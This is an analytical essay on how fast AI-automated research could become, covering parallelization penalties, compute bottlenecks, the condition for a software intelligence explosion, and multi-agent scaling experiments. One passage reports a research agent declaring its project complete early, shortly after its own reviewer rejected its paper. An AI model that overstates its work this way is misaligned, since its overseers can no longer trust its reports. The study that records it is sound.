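where δ is a constant and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the technology improves. The exponent λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the parallelization penalty, which is the shortfall in progress when researchers work side by side. Some of them duplicate each other's work, and none can build on results that their colleagues have not yet produced. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast.

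| λ | Speed-up from 1,000 times as many researchers | From a million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 4,000 |
| 0.75 | 178 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Nobody knows λ well. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 and write that they know of no good evidence for any value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology in general and explains why λ is hard to measure. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that technology grows at λ/β times that rate. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year, the rate the paper assumes for the whole economy. But λ = 0.375 and β = 1.2 also give 1.25%. The two pairs imply different growth only when research effort changes abruptly.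 A thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress 178-fold under the first pair and 13-fold under the second. Research effort has mostly grown gradually, so past growth is weak evidence about the effect of a sudden surge.

### More researchers or faster ones

Faster thinking avoids the parallelization penalty. If researchers, their computers and their experiments all ran a thousand times faster, progress would be a thousand times faster whatever the value of λ, because the team would be no larger and would duplicate no more work. A thousand times as many researchers would speed progress up only about 32-fold if λ is 0.5. The full gain from faster thinking requires that nothing else keeps the researchers waiting.

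Davidson and Houlden put both effects into one model. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They also assume that thinking contributes half of software progress and computing power for experiments the other half, so they raise the gain in thinking to the power of 0.5. For the extra copies, they also apply λ = 0.6:

- 30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8 times the progress
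- 30 times the thinking speed: 30^0.5 = 5.5 times the progress

Together these make progress about 15 times faster. In this model, matching a 30-fold gain in speed would take about 290 times as many researchers.

The exponent of 0.5 is a rough allowance for experiments, because it accounts for a shortage of chips but not for the time each experiment takes. Once takeoff begins, the model also stops tracking speed separately and measures every improvement in software, including faster thinking, by the number of extra parallel copies that would be equally useful.

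### The argument that speed makes takeoff fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known early writers on takeoff, thought it could be very fast. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a mind like a human one but a million times faster, which could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Yudkowsky had made a similar calculation, in which a year of thought takes 31 seconds. A fast mind can use each conclusion in its next thought, so it can complete a long chain of reasoning that a million slower minds could not divide among themselves. Davidson and Houlden write that Bostrom finds a transition lasting days or weeks plausible, and that Yudkowsky (2013) expects an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

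Bostrom recognized that the outside world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, and suggested that it would prefer to work with digital objects. AI research is mostly digital, which makes it a better candidate for this speed-up than drug development. But even a fast thinker has to wait for experiments to run. Present models are also far from a million times human speed, even by the generous measure of counting layers.

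In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use much smaller numbers to argue for speed. They compare three imaginary AI companies with the same total amount of computing for research.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading companies | Mixed, with some of the best | All among the world's best |
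| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland expect most readers to agree that SlowCorp would achieve very little in its week, and they guess that NormalCorp could match its progress in at most a tenth of the time that a simple comparison of compute would suggest. Because the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, they conclude that full automation should speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of about 20 times.

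They include a severe parallelization penalty. The workforce grows fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second, but the two increases have about the same effect if λ is 0.7 in the first step and 0.3 in the second. The argument therefore depends mostly on working time and quality.

A sceptic can reply that the two steps are not alike. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat, but one with a hundred times as much gains little. Similarly, AI companies may already have enough researchers for their chips. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either chips or researchers useless. They also imagine aliens who have the same chips but think 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could make the same objection to hiring human-speed researchers, and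 they would be wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that the gains run out exactly at human speed, but it doesn't show how large any further gains would be.

The thought experiment also sets aside the serial depth of experiments. Taken literally, AutomatedCorp could run a five-year training run on 50,000 chips. A real automated company would have to finish the same run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, and the thought experiment assumes that it can. An experiment that can't be compressed this way is a much greater obstacle for fast researchers than for slow ones, because a month-long training run lasts more than four years to researchers who think 50 times as fast as people.

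In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews by the research nonprofit Forethought, AI researchers who were asked about a similar scenario guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. They suggested that abundant AI labour could remove subtle bugs, stop unpromising experiments early and run more experiments at small scale, though some thought these savings would be minor.

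### A limit set by compute for experiments

Another view is that automated researchers would soon have more ideas than they could test. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyses this objection with a formula that economists use for factories, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

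Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking, and Y is the pace of progress, each measured relative to today. ρ measures how well K and L can replace each other. If ρ is negative, neither can completely replace the other.

Suppose compute stays at its present level, so K = 1, and ρ = −0.2. As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero and only the first term remains, so Y approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. Even an unlimited number of researchers, however intelligent and fast, could make progress no more than 32 times faster.

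| Amount of thinking | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy mostly lie between −1.2 and −0.15. Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that compute could stop an explosion early. But the ceiling is hard to measure. Forethought notes that many estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and in that range the three values of ρ predict almost the same output, as the first row of the table shows.

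Forethought gives several other reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research. Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize production around a newly abundant input. Fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. The economic estimates also cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. In addition, a company might have several routes to better AI, and it would be enough for one of them not to need large experiments. Forethought also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, but this is a judgement about the quantity in dispute.

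Perhaps the most important reason is that research depends on the number of experiments, which can grow even when the number of chips does not. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments with such models on the same chips.

The usual reply is that only experiments close in size to the largest models provide useful evidence. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the number of these experiments has fallen as training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a reader asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models as small as GPT-2. Greenblatt suggested that an automated company could build smaller models, trained with around 10²⁵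 FLOP, and perfect its methods at that size. Greenblatt estimated that this would give up about four years of algorithmic progress.

The dispute remains open. Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses how automated researchers running small experiments might miss inventions, such as the transformer, that pay off only at large scale. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well researchers can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two looked like good substitutes in one version of the analysis, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of leading models. Data from only four companies cannot settle which version is right.

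Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the difference hardly matters until AI labour is more than a thousand times the human contribution. The table suggests that it matters earlier, since the results for the two values already differ by a factor of three at that point. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) will increase 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

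The CES ceiling depends on total compute, so doubling the number of chips would double the ceiling. The formula leaves out serial depth, because it gives the same result for a thousand short experiments as for one long experiment that uses the same total number of operations.

### When does self-improvement accelerate?

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without extra hardware. Eth and Davidson gave the standard condition for one in a 2025 report for Forethought. Let r be the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

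In Davidson and Houlden's version of the research equation, r = λα/β, where α is the exponent of 0.5 for thinking. The condition describes a race between a growing AI workforce and ideas that get harder to find. Their middle estimates are r = 1.2 and λα = 0.3. Each doubling of software then makes further progress 19% harder but increases the effective research effort by 23%, so the next doubling takes about 3% less time. In general,

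next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(λα × (1/r − 1))

For a given r, the parallelization penalty therefore affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

If r stayed at 1.2 and the first doubling took 11 days, all later doublings would take about 11 months in total, after which the equation gives infinitely good software. To avoid this, Davidson and Houlden assume that software has a limit and that r falls as software approaches it. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limit, and progress then slows.

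The estimate of r involves a lot of judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from about 1.4, the figure for computer vision from work introduced in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* They raise it to 4, mainly because better training also makes models more capable, then lower it to 1.2 because compute would stop growing and the easiest improvements would be gone. Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6.

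They also have to guess how much faster progress would become as soon as AI takes over the research, and they use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. After running many simulations with different values, they conclude that an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but would be unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten years into the same time.

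These results depend heavily on the guess about the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone means six years of software progress. If the pace stayed constant after the jump, a sixfold jump would be enough to achieve this within one year. Their range gives a jump that large a probability of 60%, and gives the twentyfold jump needed for ten years of progress a probability of 17%. Both figures almost match their results, so their one-year forecasts are weak evidence about whether AI progress would speed up further progress. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. In the simulations, at least three years of progress fit into four months 41% of the time, compared with 21% if the pace stayed constant after the jump.

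Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides r into two conditions. AI has to become efficient enough to supply more research labour from the same chips, and capable enough to take over the remaining human tasks. If AI could do half of all research tasks in this model, an unlimited supply of it would speed up research only about sixfold, and if it could do 90%, about 370-fold. The values for both conditions must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, though the efficiency value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations.

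In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) is much more sceptical and calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The disagreement shows how poorly anyone can measure these returns, and both sides ask for better data.

All of these estimates leave serial experiments out or treat them briefly. Tadepalli's model covers only AI's ability to replace human thinking and excludes any shortage of compute for training or experiments. Eth and Davidson recognize both that fixed compute limits parallel experiments and that each new training run might take months. Davidson and Houlden's main simulations include training time in the initial jump but not in the later acceleration.

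### A ceiling on dividing the work

Another weakness of the research equation is that it implies enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Even with λ = 0.3, multiplying their number by 10¹⁰ makes progress a thousand times faster. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

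Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes that effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work. In this model, once there are as many researchers as the technology can support, adding more has no effect until the technology improves. Anthropic's agent teams are an example of this parallelization technology because they let more AI agents work productively on one project. Another would be a factory simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once.

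In AI research, this ceiling comes from the serial depth of experiments and the need for coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and decide who should pursue what. They can't try everything at once, because even if every weight in a 10-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models.

Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI does all the research:

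1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows. The ceiling then makes no difference, and the usual models are right.
2. It improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

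To see how much the ceiling could matter, suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the number of AI researchers doubles whenever software doubles, and the first doubling takes three months. The ceiling limits research from the beginning and rises as some power of the level of software.

| How the ceiling rises | Each doubling takes | Time until growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the workforce | 16% less time than the last | 19 months |
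| As software^0.75 | 8% less time | 36 months |
| As software^0.5 | The same time | Never |

In the last row, software still doubles every three months, so an AI industry in the third case could change very quickly. Trammell's argument is about whether progress keeps accelerating.

In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. The estimates of r come from a period when companies could probably use nearly all the researchers they had, so they don't show how many more the companies could use.

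Others had partly captured this idea. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing AI workforce would do the most parallelizable tasks first, so each further addition would be less useful. Greenblatt and Lifland's drop in λ from 0.7 to 0.3 has the same effect. In both cases every extra researcher still adds something, whereas at Trammell's ceiling extra researchers add nothing.

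There are several possible replies to Trammell, who raises some of them. AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Identical copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so automation could raise the ceiling by a large amount at once. Engineers could also make the copies think differently from one another, though at present copies tend to share the same biases. Davidson and Houlden had earlier suggested that AI systems might exchange internal states directly instead of communicating in words, and guessed that better coordination could make them 3 to 10 times more efficient. These changes would help with coordination but would not shorten a long experiment.

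A further reply, based on Forethought's point about reorganizing production, is that fast-thinking AI researchers may also need only days to develop better ways to divide their work. Trammell notes that raising the ceiling is itself a research problem with the same constraints. How quickly they could raise it depends on whether testing a new way of organizing thousands of agents takes hours or months.

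Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues, much like Trammell, that more agents finish many tasks sooner but add surprisingly little on the hardest problems. Naam cautions that there have been few experiments and that the returns may change. Trammell proposes testing this directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to improve the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Fixing the time separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of later ideas. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the limit on what parallel agents can achieve rises.

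### Do the steps get shorter?

Bostrom and Trammell both think that serial steps matter, but they draw different conclusions about takeoff. Bostrom focuses mainly on steps of thought, which AI can take much faster than people, and argues for a fast takeoff. Trammell focuses on steps that extra researchers cannot speed up, and argues that takeoff could be delayed. Research contains both kinds of step, so the effect on takeoff depends on how much AI can shorten the experiments as well as the thinking between them.

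Suppose one round of research takes ten days of thinking and ten days of experiments. Researchers who think 50 times as fast would finish a round in 10.2 days, about half the original time. Thinking even faster could save at most another 0.2 days. Cutting the experiments to a tenth of their length would save nine days, so a round would take 1.2 days and progress would be almost 17 times as fast as at the start.

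AI could shorten experiments by testing ideas on smaller models, stopping failing runs early, or finding algorithms that need fewer training steps. It could also spread a run over more chips, since today's large runs take far longer than the minimum set by latency. A company could do this with the chips it already has, but it could then run fewer experiments at once. Faster chips would shorten every step, but designing and manufacturing them would take too long to help in a purely software-driven intelligence explosion.

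Davidson and Houlden test a version of their model in which training time matters. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training has to take half as long, and the company gives up one doubling of software to achieve this. The probabilities change by no more than two percentage points, which supports those who expect a fast takeoff. The change is small largely because of the assumption that training can keep getting shorter on these terms. A 90-day run halved seven times would take about 17 hours. If runs became even shorter, the chain of optimizer steps could become a limit, which this version of the model does not include.

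Even a moderate fixed delay can matter if AI has to go through many generations. Suppose reaching far beyond human ability takes ten generations, each trained with the help of the one before, and the first takes six months. If every generation takes 30% less time than the last, the total is about 19 months. If three months of every generation are a fixed delay and only the rest shrinks by 30% each time, the total is about 40 months.

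The delay would matter less with fewer generations. Some improvements, such as better tools or ways to organize agents, need no new model, and others need only brief further training. A company could therefore make a lot of progress between long training runs, especially if one run combines many improvements that its researchers tested separately. The delay would be longest if each major improvement became visible only in a full-sized model trained with the previous improvement.

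## What AI-run research shows so far

AI agents can now work on research problems for days at a time, so researchers have begun to measure what happens when more of them work together. So far, the results depend heavily on whether the task can be split into parts and how quickly someone can check the answer.

### Teams that share one budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The members of an independent team never communicate, and a program combines their answers. In a decentralized team they exchange messages, in a centralized team they report to a manager agent, and in a hybrid team they do both. The study covered 260 combinations of team, model and task, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every system had the same instructions, tools and total compute, so the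 members of a team had to share the amount of compute that a single agent had to itself.

| Task | Kind of team | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralized | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralized | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four (independent did worst) | −39% to −70% |

These changes are relative, so a gain of 80.8% would raise a score from 30% to 54%. A question about a company's finances may need several facts that different agents can look up at the same time. In the planning game, each move affects which moves are possible later, so the work is hard to divide.

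Extra agents might still help with planning, despite these losses. The study fixed the total token budget, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens to think with, and Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to this shortage. A laboratory in a hurry could give every agent a full budget. The study therefore measures how well teams use a given amount of compute, not how much time they could save.

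Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than 45% of a benchmark alone. By one measure, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams, where the manager checked the work. The statistical model behind these patterns accounts for only about 37% of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best kind of team in 87% of held-out test cases. It is therefore more useful for choosing a kind of team than for predicting how much that team will gain.

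### More agents in a fixed time

In Trammell's proposed experiment, the time is fixed and total compute grows with the number of agents. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, did something similar on a small scale at Meta. They gave their system 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate prediction programs. Each worker in the system had its own GPU and could build on any worker's earlier programs, which were stored in a shared database. The table shows the average percentile the system would have reached among the human entrants.

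| Workers | After 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight workers did slightly better in 3 hours than one worker did in 24, with the same total GPU time. Up to that point, the work divided almost perfectly. But eight workers did hardly better than four after the first few hours, and eight workers that shared nothing ended up about where a single worker did. (The standard errors are 3.4 to 3.9 points, so small differences mean little.)

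Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, in which N is the number of workers, t is the time in hours and the logarithms are base 10:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

By this formula, a single worker would need about 36 hours to match what eight workers achieve in three. The formula cannot reveal a ceiling like Trammell's, because under it the score always approaches 100 as the number of workers grows. It also predicts that eight workers will beat four by 3.6 points after 72 hours. They did not, though chance could explain this.

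A better model helped as much as a large increase in time. Eight workers using Google's Gemini 3.1 reached 71.7 in three hours, a level that had taken 24 hours with Gemini 3.0.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, came closer to Trammell's experiment by running up to 100 agents for 12 hours. Their 12 tasks included writing fast GPU programs, improving machine-learning methods and translating a mathematical proof into a computer-checkable form. A program scored every attempt. The agents used a model with 27 billion parameters, and teammates posted what they had tried in a shared forum.

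On the four tasks tested with very large teams, the score fell every time the team grew from 64 agents to 100. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the result from one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of these tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that had never communicated.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts scores about

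μ + σ √(2 ln N)

The square root of a logarithm grows slowly, so going from 10 independent agents to 100 raises the best score by only about one standard deviation. Working as a team raises the mean instead. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. The ten agents worked for the same time in both cases, so the team's extra 9.9 points must have come from what its agents shared.

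Sharing also leads agents to copy one another. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team catch up quickly, but it can make a large team settle on one approach too early. Splitting agents into separate teams keeps several approaches in use.

The drop at 100 agents is weaker evidence than the results for small teams. Wang and colleagues ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times per task, and in teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts. A better forum might have prevented the drop, which would fit Trammell's view that the ceiling depends on the tools for coordinating work.

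They also tried replacing the forum with a manager agent that assigned the work. When the task was to locate sources of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team with a forum scored 76.5. Kim and colleagues found that managers limit the spread of errors, but here the scoring program already caught bad solutions, and the workers had to wait for the manager.

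*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of software development, found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight agents. Larger teams used more tokens, both per agent and in total. Token counts don't measure time, so a larger team might still have finished sooner.

Few reports give the number of agents, the cost and the elapsed time together. Wang and colleagues nearly do, since all their agents worked for 12 hours and they compared methods at equal cost. On the proof task, eight teams of ten small-model agents scored 52.0, while five agents using the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.9 at the same cost. The small-model teams did better on four of the eight tasks compared at equal cost.

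Nobody appears to have published the experiment Trammell suggested, in which progressively larger teams work on NanoGPT for a fixed time. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained an agent on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs, but compared training methods, not team sizes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has classified speedrun improvements by whether people or agents made them, according to its *Notes*. That record cannot show what a larger team would have achieved in the same time.

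Single agents have improved quickly on a related task. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark reports Anthropic's tests of how much its models can speed up a small training program. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Because the models changed between tests, these figures are evidence of better agents but do not help estimate λ.

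### Letting agents run longer

More time sometimes helps very little. On the network task, Wang and colleagues' agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared a forum for six hours used the same number of agent-hours as one agent working for twelve and scored 5.4 points more. But Wang and colleagues varied session length on only this task, and the AIRA2 system with eight workers was still improving between 24 and 72 hours.

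Agents may also fail to use the time they have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects that lasted several days. In one, the agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never revised its approach. The agents in both projects spent less than half their budget for model use, and one declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper. The study suggests that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from records of human work. If so, training could fix much of the problem.

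Another limit is the time it takes to run code. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents working under a fixed deadline spent 54% to 73% of their time running code and other tools, depending on the model. By Amdahl's law, even a model that wrote instantly would make these agents only 1.4 to 1.9 times faster. Any further speed-up would require running the code faster or running less of it.

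### Are the laboratories speeding up?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

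According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4.

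METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But a company also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. The calculation uses the formula

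software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and Anthropic also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast. This argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, so figures for its actual research compute would be a better test.

Anthropic's safety policy also tries to separate the two causes. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that progress be twice as fast as before and that the cause plausibly be AI doing research rather than additional compute (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Neither the policy nor METR's estimate separates the effect of faster agents from that of more numerous or more capable ones.

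METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is some evidence against a very low ceiling, but a doubling is too small to test a higher one, because faster thinking alone could almost double the pace even if experiments took up half of every round of research.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so their attention may limit how many agents can usefully work at once. But a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu,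 one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

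The most dramatic figures come from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) the loss that the company's models had reached before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for METR that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

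Faster research is only one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up this stage of training for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and use much more compute at the same time. If two years of stored improvements came into use over six months, along with the improvements from those six months, progress would look five times as fast even though the pace of research had not changed.

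Loss also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Broader measures of capability have not shown the same sudden change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token in a single pass, whereas many benchmarks let it reason in writing before answering. A model could therefore get much better at prediction without improving as much at using a long chain of thought.

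### The time and cost of AI discoveries

Companies have announced many AI discoveries in mathematics and cryptography in 2026 but have rarely disclosed how long the work took or what it cost. One exception is an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

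These figures suggest that the search was wide. A single chain written at 100 tokens a second for 60 hours would contain about 22 million tokens, which would cost about $2,200 even at $100 per million. Most of the money must have gone to parallel work or to repeatedly reading long texts, but the totals aren't broken down between the two. A wide search can also include a long chain, since 60 hours gives agents time to build on one another's results many times.

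Other discoveries come with even less detail about how the model was run. Khanna, Putterman and Song credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas behind a faster method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they say only that they used a mixture of its "Ultra and Max effort" settings. Higher effort can mean longer reasoning, more attempts or both.

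The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day illustrate how parallel work can produce less than it seems to. Aaronson thinks their methods look similar. Anthropic's proof shows that certain algebraic circuits must have size at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)), while OpenAI's gives the slightly weaker bound exp((log n)^(5/4)). Both companies paid for the search, but the two proofs together added little more to mathematics than one would have. Agents within one company could avoid some of this duplication by sharing their results.

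### Why quick checks help

A computer can check a formal proof without information about how it was found. This makes the work easier to divide, because a team can state an intermediate result precisely, give it to one agent and accept any proof that passes the check. Wrong proofs never reach the other agents, which prevents the spread of errors that Kim and colleagues found in independent teams. Wang and colleagues measured their largest gain from teamwork on the proof task, where the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

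Quick checks also reduce the time needed to complete the chains that remain. Suppose a project needs 50 rounds, each of which takes an hour of work and depends on the result of the last. The project takes about two days if checking each result takes a minute, but nearly two years if each check is a two-week experiment. Adding agents would not shorten the project in either case unless they found a way to use fewer rounds.

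Slow experiments also limit parallel work, because each one occupies chips that other agents could use. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that an agent that waits for each result can test only about 1 to 20 programs a day on demanding machine-learning tasks.

The results must also be reliable. When the AIRA2 agents measured their own results inconsistently, lucky scores misled the search, and the average percentile slipped from 56.8 after 24 hours to 56.3 after 72. With a fixed, hidden test, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Small, quick experiments in AI research can similarly mislead researchers if the results do not hold for large models.

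The experiments that increased the number of agents in a team all used tasks that a program could score, and none lasted longer than three days. These conditions favour larger teams. A laboratory that needs a month-long training run to test each idea would probably gain much less from 100 agents, unless smaller experiments can reliably predict the result.
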